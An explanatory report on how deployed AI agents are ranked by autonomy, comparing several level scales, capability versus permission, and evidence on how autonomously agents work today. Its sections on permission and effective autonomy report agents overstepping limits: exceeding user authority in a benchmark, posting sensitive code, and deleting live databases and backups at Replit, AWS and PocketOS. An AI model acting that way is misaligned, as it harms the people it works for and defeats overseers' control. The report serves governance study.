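# How much autonomy deployed AI agents should have, and what a governance review should check before full autonomy

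## AI agents and the scales that rank their autonomy

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to plan a piece of work and then carries it out through tools, for instance by sending messages, editing files, running code or moving money. These tools distinguish it from a chatbot, which can explain a shop's refund policy but can't pay the refund as an agent with access to the payment system can. An agent's autonomy is how much it does without a person taking part. In practice, this ranges from a person approving every step to no human involvement during the work, and researchers, companies and industry bodies have published scales that divide the range into levels.

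The word "agent" has no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", whereas Anthropic describes systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A program that follows a fixed script from complaint to payment would arguably be an agent under OpenAI's definition but not under Anthropic's. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science, the oldest from 1995, and identifies four properties from them: autonomy, the power to affect an environment, the complexity of the goals an agent can pursue, and generality across domains. It grades each property separately, so a high rank for autonomy does not indicate how much an agent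 can affect its environment.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, also separate an agent's autonomy from its capacity to act on the world. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little capacity to act, but its autonomy is high if it runs all day in the background without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback has more capacity to act and less autonomy. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, where the user is whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI agent. Its scale has five levels, L1 to L5, each named after the user's role.

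### One refund queue at five levels

Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools, computer and request the same and change only the user's role, to show that autonomy is a design choice. In their example, the user requests a research report on the economic impact of generative AI, but the same exercise works with a task that moves money.

Suppose a retailer has an agent that handles customer refunds. It can read orders and customers' emails, look up the refund policy, write to customers and send money back to a card. Each morning a support worker tells it to clear the queue. The worker is the agent's user, and the customers are the people its actions affect. In today's queue, one customer wants $40 back for a kettle that arrived cracked, and has sent a photo of it. Another wants $900 back for a laptop that they say never came, although the courier's records show a delivery.

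At L1 the user is an operator. The support worker opens the requests, decides what each customer gets, and asks the agent for help such as a summary of the order history, the policy clause on damage in transit or a draft reply. The agent may make suggestions unprompted, but it executes nothing until the worker invokes it or approves. It leaves judgments of preference to the worker, such as whether the laptop customer deserves the benefit of the doubt. The worker controls the whole plan and can veto any action. Feng and colleagues think L1 suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, where a wrong action is expensive or could have legal consequences.

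At L2, the user is the agent's collaborator. The agent drafts a plan for the queue, and the worker edits it directly, keeping the disputed claims and giving the agent the damaged-goods cases. The two then work in parallel from a shared list. If the agent's email about the kettle strikes the wrong tone, the worker rewrites it. If the agent gets stuck in a loop, the worker takes over the case and finishes it. At this level, the agent and the worker must each be able to pass control to the other and see how far the work has progressed.

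At L3, the agent does most of the planning and execution, and the user becomes a consultant. The agent works through the queue on its own initiative and asks the worker for knowledge that the worker is likely to have, such as how the shop usually treats a long-standing customer whose parcel has gone missing. The worker can pause the agent, comment, and send it back to redo a step. But the worker may no longer be able to take over a case or edit the output by hand, and now influences the work by messaging the agent. Feng and colleagues require an interface that draws out substantive feedback, not just a yes or no.

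At L4, the user is an approver, who mostly just says yes or no. Before the run, the worker sets conditions, for example that any refund above $200 needs approval. The agent refunds the kettle without asking. For the laptop, it decides what to do, perhaps refund in full, and waits for the worker to approve or reject that decision. Apart from such consequential actions, the agent contacts the worker only when it cannot continue, for example because a password is missing or a failure has halted the work. The worker's control depends heavily on the conditions. If nobody has specified them, the agent has to recognise consequential actions by itself, which Feng and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

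At L5 the user is an observer. The agent settles both claims by paying or refusing them, then writes to the customers. If a card rejects the payment, the agent tries another route, such as store credit, and carries on. The worker can only read the activity log or press an emergency off switch that stops everything the agent is doing. They cannot refuse the laptop refund while letting the rest of the queue proceed.

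The retailer could move between these arrangements without replacing the model or adding a tool. An L number therefore describes how an organisation has divided the work between agent and user, not what the agent can do. L2, L3 and L4 are the intermediate levels, and the rest of this report uses "full autonomy" to mean L5.

### Undersea arms and self-driving cars

People were ranking machines by their independence before AI agents existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms at different degrees of automation. They were particularly interested in supervisory control, in which a machine makes its own decisions for short periods and in restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and occasionally operates it directly or reprograms it. An L4 refund agent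 would fit this description fairly well.

Most recent scales are modeled on levels of driving automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as *J3016* and first issued in 2014, defines six levels, from 0 to 5. The levels depend on who does the driving, who takes over when something goes wrong, and whether the system works only in a stated domain, such as particular roads or speeds. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while a driver watches the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures within its domain, and at Level 5 it does all this wherever a human could drive, though a person still chooses the destination.

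SAE International calls these levels descriptive rather than normative. A level records how roles are divided, not whether that division should be allowed. The roles are those the design assigns, so a driver who stops watching the road is still classified as the driver.

The scale for agents borrows its level numbers from the scale for self-driving cars, but the levels don't all correspond. An L4 agent depends on its user to resolve whatever it cannot, so in that respect it is closer to a Level 3 car than to a Level 4 car, which doesn't need a person to take over.

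### Three other scales for agents

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a six-level proposal from its chief executive, Jim Reavis. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, modelled it openly on the driving levels and offered it as the start of a conversation, with no claim to have finished a standard. The steps follow what a person authorises:

- At Level 0 the system only informs, and people perform every action.
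- At Level 1 a person approves each action before the system executes it.
- At Level 2 a person approves a plan or a batch, and the agent works through it alone.
- At Level 3 people draw boundaries, by type of action, by system or by value. The agent decides freely inside them and refers everything else; Reavis's example is an agent that approves expenses up to $1,000.
- At Level 4 the scope is broad, and people watch for anomalies and step in when something looks wrong.
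- At Level 5 the agent can set its own goals and potentially modify its own behaviour, under strategic oversight only.

ExxonMobil's scale comes from its internal reviews of AI projects. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ranks how much autonomy the company permits an agent, from A1 to A5, and gives each level a nickname for the human role. At A1, "hands on", a person calls the agent for one bounded task at a time. At A2, "instructions on", the agent advises and people carry out every action. At A3, "eyes on", the agent carries out multi-step work under supervision, and each action must be approved, reversible or otherwise limited in the damage it can do. At A4, "mind on", people set the goal and guardrails in advance but don't approve individual steps, even though some may be irreversible. At A5, "mind off", the agent makes and executes decisions under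 a policy the organisation has written and authorised, and the organisation answers for the results.

The third scale comes from *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, working draft, September 2026), which proposes a profile for every agent that banks and other financial firms deploy. Each profile makes a testable claim that the agent functions reliably at a stated tier of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. Each tier specifies what the agent does and what takes over when it cannot continue.

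A T0 system reads and suggests. At T1 a person invokes each action. At T2 the agent performs a multi-step task inside strict bounds, and a person approves every material action after seeing exactly which record or account it will affect. At T3 the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. Through T3 a person is the fallback where one is needed, but at T4 the system is its own fallback. Nobody approves T4 actions as they happen, and software blocks any action outside the agent's bounds. When the agent cannot go on, it enters a safe state that the firm has defined and tested, and a person is then notified.

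Hsu and colleagues add a status, U ("unprofiled"), for an agent whose bounds, fallback or permitted actions nobody has specified. They treat U as a finding to fix, not as a level above T4. They also differ from the driving standard in the evidence they use. If the logs of a T2 agent show people approving by reflex, they would class it as T3 whatever its settings.

### Where the scales line up and where they do not

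The table matches the four scales by the part that people still play. The matches are approximate, and some rows conceal real differences.

| What people still do | Feng, McDonald and Zhang's levels | Cloud Security Alliance | ExxonMobil | Agent Reliability Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perform every action, with the agent's information or advice | L1 | Level 0 | A2 | T0 |
| Invoke or approve single actions | L1 | Level 1 | A1 | T1 |
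| Share, steer or approve a longer task | L2 and L3 | Level 2 | A3 | T2 |
| Deal with the cases the agent refers to them | L4 | Level 3 | A4 | T3 |
| Watch, or learn of the actions afterwards | L5 | Level 4 | A5 | T4 |
| Give strategic oversight while the agent sets goals | none | Level 5 | none | none, or status U |

The ExxonMobil scale ranks an agent that only advises above one that acts on command, while the Cloud Security Alliance's scheme and the Agent Reliability Profile rank it below. ExxonMobil's order fits the scale's own criteria, because Zheng and colleagues also rank by how far an error can reach. A mistake in a single invoked task stays within that task, and the person who asked for it can correct it, whereas bad advice can spoil a decision without anyone noticing.

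L2 has no true counterpart in the other three scales. They grade how much permission an agent needs, and none has a level for two parties working side by side and trading tasks.

Further up, L4 and A4 share a row, although they would treat the $900 laptop differently. An L4 agent would stop before paying, because a consequential action needs a person's approval. An A4 agent could pay without asking if the payment fell within guardrails people had set beforehand.

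The loosest match is between Level 4 and T4. In both, people no longer approve actions. But Reavis describes Level 4 as a stage at which people no longer define narrow boundaries either, whereas a T4 agent must have a boundary that software enforces. A refund agent that pays claims of up to $100 by itself, and whose payment system rejects anything larger, is therefore at the top of the T scale. On the Cloud Security Alliance's scale, it looks more like Level 3, two steps below the top.

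### What "the top level" means

The refund agent would work quite differently at the top of each of the four scales. At L5, the support worker has a log and an off switch. At the Cloud Security Alliance's Level 5, the agent might decide that the shop's real problem is misleading product descriptions, leave the queue and start rewriting the website, changing its own instructions along the way. At A5, it decides claims under a refund policy that the retailer has written, authorised and accepted responsibility for. At T4, it pays refunds without approval up to a limit that it technically cannot exceed.

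The rule that no agent should run at the top level looks wrong as a general rule about T4, the top of the T scale. It would prohibit the refund agent with the $100 limit. It would also prohibit real-time screening for card fraud, which Hsu and colleagues give as their example of T4. In that example, a model accepts or declines a payment within milliseconds under pre-set rules. No person could approve those decisions one by one at that speed, so prohibiting T4 would effectively ban the service.

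On the Cloud Security Alliance's scale, the same words prohibit only agents that choose their own goals. They still allow fraud screening and the limited refund agent. The rule is easy to defend here, as Reavis himself considers Level 5 unsuitable for businesses today. Someone could therefore accept the rule on this scale and reject it on the T scale without changing their mind about any real system.

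The other two scales give less clear answers. If the refund agent passes claims above $100 to the support worker, it is an L4 agent and the rule does not apply. If it declines those claims and has no way to contact the worker, it is an L5 agent and the rule prohibits it. At ExxonMobil, the line between A4 and A5 similarly depends on whether people remain available to handle exceptions or the policy has settled every case in advance.

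L5 also doesn't require an agent to be bounded, as the T scale does. An agent confined to a simulation and an agent with an open-ended mandate over a company's bank account can both be at L5, since neither has a user who can intervene. Hsu and colleagues would assign status U to the second agent, and the company would have to repair it, suspend it or formally accept a high risk. Arguments about "full autonomy" can go wrong when one side has a bounded system in mind and the other an unbounded one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, adapted from the driving levels, adds another meaning, since its top grade is an agent that performs all tasks "without oversight or control". An L5 agent would not reach that grade if someone reads its log and it has a working off switch.

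One position on how much autonomy organisations should grant consists of three claims, which are clearest on the scale of Feng and colleagues:

1. Most deployed agents belong at the intermediate levels, L2 to L4.
2. Full autonomy, L5, should go only to work that is fully reversible and low in consequence.
3. Even for that work, an agent should first pass a governance review, meaning a documented decision by accountable people on whether this particular deployment may run at this particular level.

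The claims need separate evidence, because a person can hold one without the others. The case for the intermediate levels assumes that the people at those levels notice bad actions often enough to justify the delay they cause. The limit on L5 assumes that someone can tell in advance which work is reversible. This is hard to judge even for the $40 kettle refund, because the sum is small but money sent to a dishonest customer may not come back. The demand for a review assumes that reviewers would find problems the agent's developers had missed.

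A bank might agree that most of its agents need a person in the loop but still object to limiting full autonomy to reversible work. That limit would exclude an agent that declines card payments, because a payment wrongly declined at a petrol station strands the driver before anyone can correct it. Other critics think the limit is too permissive, and Feng and colleagues report that some researchers argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents at all.

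## What an agent can do, may do and does unsupervised

All three claims are about granted autonomy, which is what the responsible organisation has authorised an agent to do without asking. An agent's capability is what it can technically do, with or without permission. Its effective autonomy is what it does in practice without meaningful human scrutiny.

Suppose the retailer's refund agent can settle every claim in the queue, including the $900 laptop. The retailer has authorised it to run at L4, so the support worker must approve any refund above $200. Then the queue grows to 300 claims a day, and the worker starts clicking "approve" without opening the claims. The agent now decides the large refunds as well as the small ones, although nobody has changed a setting or agreed to this. Its effective autonomy has risen, while its capability and granted autonomy have stayed the same.

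An agent's effective autonomy can also be less than it was granted, because it may stop to ask even when it has permission to continue. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that on complex tasks, the coding agent Claude Code stops for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic also describes a "deployment overhang", in which models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. Part of the evidence comes from a test with no human interaction and no real consequences, so that part is better evidence of what models can do than of what an organisation should permit.

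*AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for putting agents into use, sets three conditions for deployment: evidence that the technology can support the work, permission under law, contract and policy, and an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk. Meeting one condition does not mean the others are met. The refund agent might pass every accuracy test, and the retailer's contracts might allow automated refunds, even if no manager has agreed to bear the cost of wrong refunds.

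### Ability without permission

Agents do not reliably follow instructions when no technical barrier enforces them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) presents 286 test tasks built from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its user's instructions. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the correct fix, but it also posts sensitive code in a reply from the user's account. The test environment deliberately leaves forbidden actions possible, because an agent may be able to delete a file without having permission to do so. A simulated user is always available and refuses any forbidden action that the agent proposes.

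The researchers ran four models at two reasoning-effort settings in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the configurations. More reasoning effort made almost no difference. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when they encountered malicious content containing commands or misleading information (17.6%). The rate was 14.0% in runs where the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% in the rest, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

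The tasks are based on cases in which agents had already gone wrong, so 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday work, but it is high enough to matter to anyone who sets limits in a prompt. If the retailer writes "never refund more than $200" in the agent's instructions but does not enforce the limit in the payment system, the limit holds only as long as the model complies. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, which draws on 695 publicly reported incidents. In one, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's live database during an explicit freeze on changes. They conclude that a typed prohibition is not a real boundary, because the agent weighs it against its other instructions and can still cross it.

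### ExxonMobil's two-step procedure

ExxonMobil's procedure assesses capability before permission. Zheng and colleagues define five capability levels, C1 to C5, and each caps the permitted level on the A scale.

| Capability level | What the system can do | Highest permitted level | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Perceive or do simple reasoning, and return a result when called | A1, hands on | A pattern-recognition model |
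| C2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | A2, instructions on | Predictive maintenance |
| C3 | Plan, use tools and complete tasks that people define | A3, eyes on | AI data analysis |
| C4 | Plan and complete an open-ended workflow from a goal | A4, mind on | Advanced coding agents |
| C5 | Run, monitor and adapt an entire operation | A5, mind off | A self-running supply chain |

C3 and C4 agents differ in how much a person has to spell out. A C3 agent can analyse a dataset that someone gives it, while a C4 agent can take the request "build a market analysis report", find the data, analyse it, and write and revise the report.

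Once reviewers have the C level, they know the highest A level the system could run at. They then weigh the potential impact, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, who is accountable and what mitigations exist. If the risk is unacceptable at that level, they consider lower levels, down to A1. An application that is too risky even at A1 should not go live, and its developers have to redesign it. The company judges what is acceptable with its existing risk questionnaires, so anyone copying the procedure needs their own risk assessment.

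The C levels describe what a system can do but give little information about how reliably it does it. A system that plans and orchestrates tools is C4 even if it often makes mistakes, which is a reason to treat the matching A level only as an upper limit.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that ExxonMobil runs one level below their ceilings. One repairs data gaps on a platform that collects live readings from drilling sensors. When a user asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent calls one specialist agent to find the gaps and another to diagnose the cause from job logs, then has a third start a repair job. The system is C4 because it works through these steps from a single goal, but it is not C5 because it does not continuously monitor itself and adapt.

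ExxonMobil runs the data-repair system at A3, where a person monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can intervene. The main concern is backfill jobs, which reprocess data to fill in missing records. An unsupervised backfill can corrupt the systems that use the data, lower the data's quality unnoticed, or waste a lot of computing power. The company is comfortable with A3 because people can check the outputs against ground truth, each specialist agent reasons through only three or four steps, and engineers can reverse the repairs. Software also limits how often the agents can loop, passes the user's identity to each tool, and keeps an audit trail that nobody can alter.

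Corrupted data downstream can be a concern even when the repairs are reversible, because rolling back a backfill does not undo a decision that someone has already based on the bad data.

The same system could also run at A2, where it would recommend repairs and people would carry them out. Zheng and colleagues consider this viable too. The company could begin at A2, move to A3 as its rollback tools improve, and return to A2 if conditions worsen, all without reassessing the system's capability.

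The other system advises engineers in unconventional oil and gas fields, who review about 20,000 unstructured field reports a year. It searches databases and operating procedures, interprets engineering drawings, identifies signs of equipment failure, and uses physics-based models to calculate equipment sizes. It can plan and use tools, but its supervising agent sends each question to one suitable specialist and does not plan around an open-ended goal. Zheng and colleagues therefore rate it C3, with some emerging features of C4.

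ExxonMobil keeps the oil-field adviser at A2, although it could technically run at A3. The adviser provides findings and recommendations, and engineers make all the consequential decisions and carry out all the consequential actions. There is no external ground truth to check its outputs against, and interpreting them often takes an engineer's tacit knowledge. Physical actions are also largely irreversible. Once a crew has installed the wrong size of equipment down a well, for example, nobody can undo the sizing decision. At A2, the adviser's mistakes are flawed recommendations, which an engineer has a chance to catch.

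It is unclear how good that chance is. Outputs that the company cannot verify independently are also hard for the engineer to verify, so A2 prevents unauthorised actions more reliably than it prevents bad decisions.

Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to run at A1 to A3, but they give no count. Those levels correspond roughly to L1 to L3 on the scale matched earlier, which is more cautious than the claim that most agents belong at L2 to L4. All six authors work for ExxonMobil companies and are describing their employer's framework. They report no error or incident rates for either system, and they leave to future work how consistently different teams would assign the levels.

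### Why the deployment gets the rating

Safin and Balta point out in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) that the same model can have read-only access to a database in one deployment and write access in another. A reviewer would therefore learn very little from a rating for the model. A rating for the product would have the same problem, since two retailers could buy the same refund agent and one could connect it to a test ledger while the other connects it to a live bank account.

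Hsu and colleagues therefore profile the deployment. They identify it by the model and its version, the harness and its policy settings, the tools, the credentials and roles, the operating environment, the accountable owner, and when this configuration was in force. A bank can use a vendor's assessment as evidence about the product, but not to classify the system it has built with that product.

Wang and colleagues argue that what a person can see, stop or undo depends on how much the agent does between points of human involvement, which the organisation fixes at deployment. The same model can therefore fail in different ways on the same task. Anthropic goes further and calls autonomy "an emergent characteristic of a deployment", shaped by the model, its users and the product. If that is right, no test before release can fully establish how autonomous an agent will be, because its users'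 habits have not yet formed.

The practical objection to profiling every agent is the work involved. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents on a shared platform, and no committee could examine every agent by hand. They propose profiling the platform as well. Its software would enforce a maximum autonomy tier and a closed register of tools for every agent built on it. Each agent would still have its own profile, but the platform could generate a basic one largely automatically. However, a single breach of the maximum tier would void the profiles of all the agents that rely on the platform.

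### Different levels for different actions

A single deployment may need more than one level. The refund agent can look up orders on its own, but its larger refunds wait for approval. Safin and Balta describe a system that sorts incoming documents for a public-sector organisation, summarises each one and emails it to the responsible unit. One design required an expert to confirm every email. As the system's classifier became more accurate, the designers left that step out of the live version. The live system sends documents at L5 when the classifier's confidence is high and refers the rest to an expert, at L4.

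In their other example, the autonomy level differs by stage. An agent converts the eligibility criteria of public funding programmes into executable rules at L5, and no one approves individual rules. When someone later searches for funding, the system works at L4 and waits for that person to check its summary of their project.

So autonomy levels can differ by action, by stage and by case. But dividing cases by a classifier's confidence can miss those where a mistake would do the most harm. A classifier could be 99% confident and still email someone's medical records to the wrong office. Safin and Balta rely partly on recipients to notice misdirected documents, and say that an agent writing directly to an official case record would need a draft stage first.

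Hsu and colleagues profile agents by type of action. Each profile lists what the agent may and may not do, using twelve classes of action that range from reading data to moving funds, changing access rights and creating further agents. Judging by action alone, they consider a fully autonomous agent that only reads data less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Ranking the two by autonomy level alone would reverse the order. They add that access to sensitive data can make a read-only agent much riskier, so a review needs to check the data as well as the list of actions.

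### Groups of agents

Rating each action separately can miss what a sequence of actions achieves. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, one agent retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and a third submits it. Together they can make a payment that none of them could make alone. Capability can also be higher for a group than for its members. Each specialist agent in ExxonMobil's data-repair system rates C3, but the whole system rates C4. Reviewers therefore have to rate the group as a whole, taking into account which agents may delegate to which and how credentials pass between them.

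The L scale needs particular care because Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another AI agent. Suppose the retailer adds a manager agent to approve large refunds. The refund agent still waits for its user's approval, so it is still at L4, but its user is now the manager agent and no person sees the laptop claim. A reviewer who examined the agents one by one would find a working approval gate and could easily miss that the support worker was no longer involved.

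Safin and Balta say that delegating to a sub-agent is one way to raise a system's effective autonomy, because the sub-agent replaces a person who used to handle that part of the work. They also warn that the sub-agent's errors are harder to attribute than a human decision.

### How effective autonomy rises without a decision

The retailer would know that it had added a manager agent, but other changes raise effective autonomy without anyone treating them as decisions about autonomy. Hsu and colleagues warn that a bounded deployment can become unbounded in this way.

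Approvals can become a reflex, as they did for the support worker with 300 claims, and people may switch them off as they grow used to an agent. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval more often than newcomers did. They also interrupted it more often, so some had evidently replaced approval with another kind of supervision.

An agent's permissions can be broader than its task requires. The best-known example is a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. According to Wang and colleagues, the company's coding agent, Kiro, inherited an engineer's elevated access while working on a bug, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment, taking a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

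Amazon disputes the press coverage of the outage. It says the outage affected one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions, and the cause was a misconfigured role, which could have led to the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, and that this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". A senior employee had told the *Financial Times* that engineers let the agent resolve the problem without intervention.

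These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's reply concerns the default setting and the engineer's permissions. If Wang and colleagues have the sequence right, the engineer's excess permissions allowed an agent to make a change that the rules reserved for two people. In that case, a fault in access control increased the agent's effective autonomy. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

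Sometimes nobody realises how broad a permission is. A Cursor coding agent doing a routine task for the company PocketOS used an access token meant for managing web domains. The token also allowed it to delete live data, and the agent erased the production database and its volume-level backups in about nine seconds. Wang and colleagues found 44 incidents in which authority given for one purpose had extended to others, though public reports cannot establish how common this is.

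An agent can also keep access that it no longer needs. *CreepScope* (2026) calls this "privilege creep" and distinguishes the authority an agent needs from what it has received, can still reach and uses. For example, an agent might legitimately read a file, update a setting and send a message, but still be able to change the setting afterwards. An attacker who takes control of a later step could then use that leftover access.

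New tools have a similar effect. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) uses the term "agentic authority drift" for changes in what an agent can or may do, which can happen while the model and code stay the same. Causes include a new tool that can write data, persistent memory and weaker approval requirements. If the retailer connected its refund agent to the loyalty scheme, the IT department might record a routine integration, but the agent could now give away points as well as money. Some agents add to their own abilities. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a coding agent that installs a software package can then do anything the package can do, so the approved scope no longer describes the running agent.

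A new model version can change an agent's behaviour even when its tools and permissions stay the same. The agent might ask fewer questions, for example, or attempt work it used to refer to a person. Safin and Balta think a stronger model could justify moving some tasks from L4 to L5. But if the vendor updates the model automatically, the agent may start working more independently before anyone has considered whether it should.

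Anthropic found that Claude Code's longest uninterrupted stretches of work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, whereas Anthropic would expect jumps if capability alone were responsible. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed along with better models.

### Why logs count for more than settings

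The setting "approval required" can stay on through all of these changes, so Hsu and colleagues classify agents by their approval logs. For an agent to count as T2, the logs must show reviewers taking time over proposals, editing some and rejecting others. A firm can also plant proposals that are harmless but clearly wrong, intercept them before they take effect, and count how many the reviewers catch.

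Permissions need the same check. If a policy limits an agent to read-only access but its credential allows it to write, the profile must record the conflict, and a later test must show what the agent can actually access.

Wang and colleagues similarly classified each incident by the role people held when the failure occurred. Feng and colleagues also doubt that anyone can establish an agent's level by inspecting its code, because the code does not capture how the agent interacts with users. They propose running the agent on test tasks without help, then adding human involvement until it succeeds. The result can be ambiguous, since an agent may fail the unaided round because it lacks the ability or because its designers made it wait for approval. Logs from real work avoid that problem because they record what people did, not what the agent would have needed.

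Logs do not exist until the agent has run, so the first approval has to rest on settings and tests. A quick check recorded in the logs may still be careful, because a worker may need only two seconds to look properly at a photo of a cracked kettle. Some human involvement also does not appear in the logs that a given reviewer can see. Anthropic, for instance, could not tell whether its customers' staff checked an agent's work at a later stage.

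Authority that an agent has never used is harder to review because it doesn't appear in logs. Before the deletion at PocketOS, a log of ordinary domain management would have contained nothing alarming, even though the token could already erase the database. Reviewers can learn from logs how an agent has been working, but they also need an inventory of its current tools and credentials to know what it could do.

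## How much autonomy deployed agents have

Organisations rarely publish their agents' logs, so estimates of how autonomously agents now work come from product documents, surveys of developers and usage data from one AI company, Anthropic. The estimates differ on whether most agents work at intermediate levels of autonomy, largely because they measure different things.

They also describe only what organisations do, which may be careless or overcautious. Even if most retailers let AI agents issue refunds without approval, the practice could still be unsafe.

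### Thirty products rated from their documents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) rated 30 prominent products, as they stood at the end of 2025, on the L1 to L5 scale. The ratings are based on public documents, websites, demonstrations and emails with developers. Most products span several levels, because the same product can answer a simple question in one session and work alone for a long time in the next.

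| Type of product | Number | Typical levels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant with tools | 12 | L1 to L3 | ChatGPT Agent can reach L4, but it asks before sensitive steps such as a checkout |
| Browser agent | 5 | L4 to L5 | Perplexity's Comet carries out a web task without pausing for the user |
| Enterprise agent, once deployed | 13 | Often L3 to L5 | A HubSpot Breeze agent can start work when a customer record changes |

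Companies use the enterprise products to build their own agents. While an employee is choosing an agent's triggers and limits, any help from AI is at L1 or L2. Once the agent is running, it may act whenever an email arrives, without human involvement. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval by default, but agents with automatic triggers can work in the background without approval, so the Index puts those agents at L5.

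That rating reflects what Breeze allows, and many companies may leave approval switched on. Staufer and colleagues chose to assess the most capable version of each product that a customer could readily set up. Their entry rules also shaped the results. A product had to reach at least L2 and handle general-purpose tasks, which ruled out simple assistants and specialised agents such as those for legal analysis. The Index also excluded agents that companies build for internal use.

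The user of an L5 agent can do little more than switch it off, so the Index's findings on stop controls matter most for the products at the top of the scale. Twenty of the 30 products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four products that run autonomously have no documented way to do either: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some enterprise platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. A retailer on such a platform could not stop a faulty refund agent without also stopping the one that answers delivery questions.

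Information about safety is much scarcer than information about other features. The Index has eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact for each of its 30 products, and 135 of these 240 fields (56%) are empty, compared with 17% of all 1,350 fields. For 25 products, developers disclose no internal safety results. Only four products have a system card (a developer's published account of a system's risks and tests) that covers the agent as well as the underlying model.

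An empty field means that the researchers found no public information about a control, not that the control is absent. IBM, for example, may have an effective stop button that its documents don't mention. The researchers also did not test any stop buttons, so a documented one may work too slowly to prevent harm. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

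*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (not Anthropic's similarly titled study) proposes scoring the code that runs an agent, which avoids the cost and risk of running the agent itself. Code should be better evidence than a product page, but outsiders often can't read it because 23 of the 30 products in the Index are fully closed source. A reviewer also couldn't tell from documents or code whether the person who clicks "approve" has read the request.

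### Business agents that stop after a few steps

Many of the agents missing from the Index are ones that companies have built for their own staff or customers. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 development teams. They received 306 valid survey responses between July and October 2025, 86 of them about systems in production or pilot use. These systems were used in 26 fields of work, most often technology, finance and corporate services, so the survey covers much more than software development.

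Sixty respondents reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. In 68% of the systems, the agent takes at most ten steps, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. Research prototypes ran for considerably longer.

The interviews help explain the short runs. Sixteen of the 20 teams had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It works out how to do each task but can't change the order. Another agent diagnoses faults in live computer systems, but it has read-only access and writes bug reports for engineers to act on. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and that agent ran in a sandbox, an environment isolated from live systems.

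The teams said they had deliberately limited their agents to make them more reliable. They often had no quick way to check an agent's work. Tests can catch mistakes in software quickly, but a mistake by an AI agent working in insurance may surface only when a payment fails or a patient's approval is late.

A short run does not establish an agent's level of autonomy. A refund agent could read an order, check the policy, pay the customer and send an email in four steps, with no one reviewing the refund before it is paid. An agent that retrieves three documents and drafts a reply for a support worker also stops within five steps, but it may be at L1.

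The percentages are also uncertain. Even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points on the 68% figure, and this sample was not random. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their professional networks and advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The survey closed in October 2025, and agents have become much more capable since then.

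### Nearly a million actions

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic counted actions instead of systems. It randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that agents had made through its public API, which lets customers build its models into their own software. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic's model Claude then classified each call, using the agent's instructions and the conversation up to that point.

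By this method, 73% of the calls appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, but that could be a limit on the agent's permissions that involves no person. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% is an upper bound on the human involvement visible in the data. Anthropic's staff checked a selection by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but that it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. This can happen when an agent moderates a message, for example, because a person wrote the text but is not steering the agent. So at least 27% of the calls had no visible human involvement, although a person may have checked some of that work later.

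People were less involved in harder work. They were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

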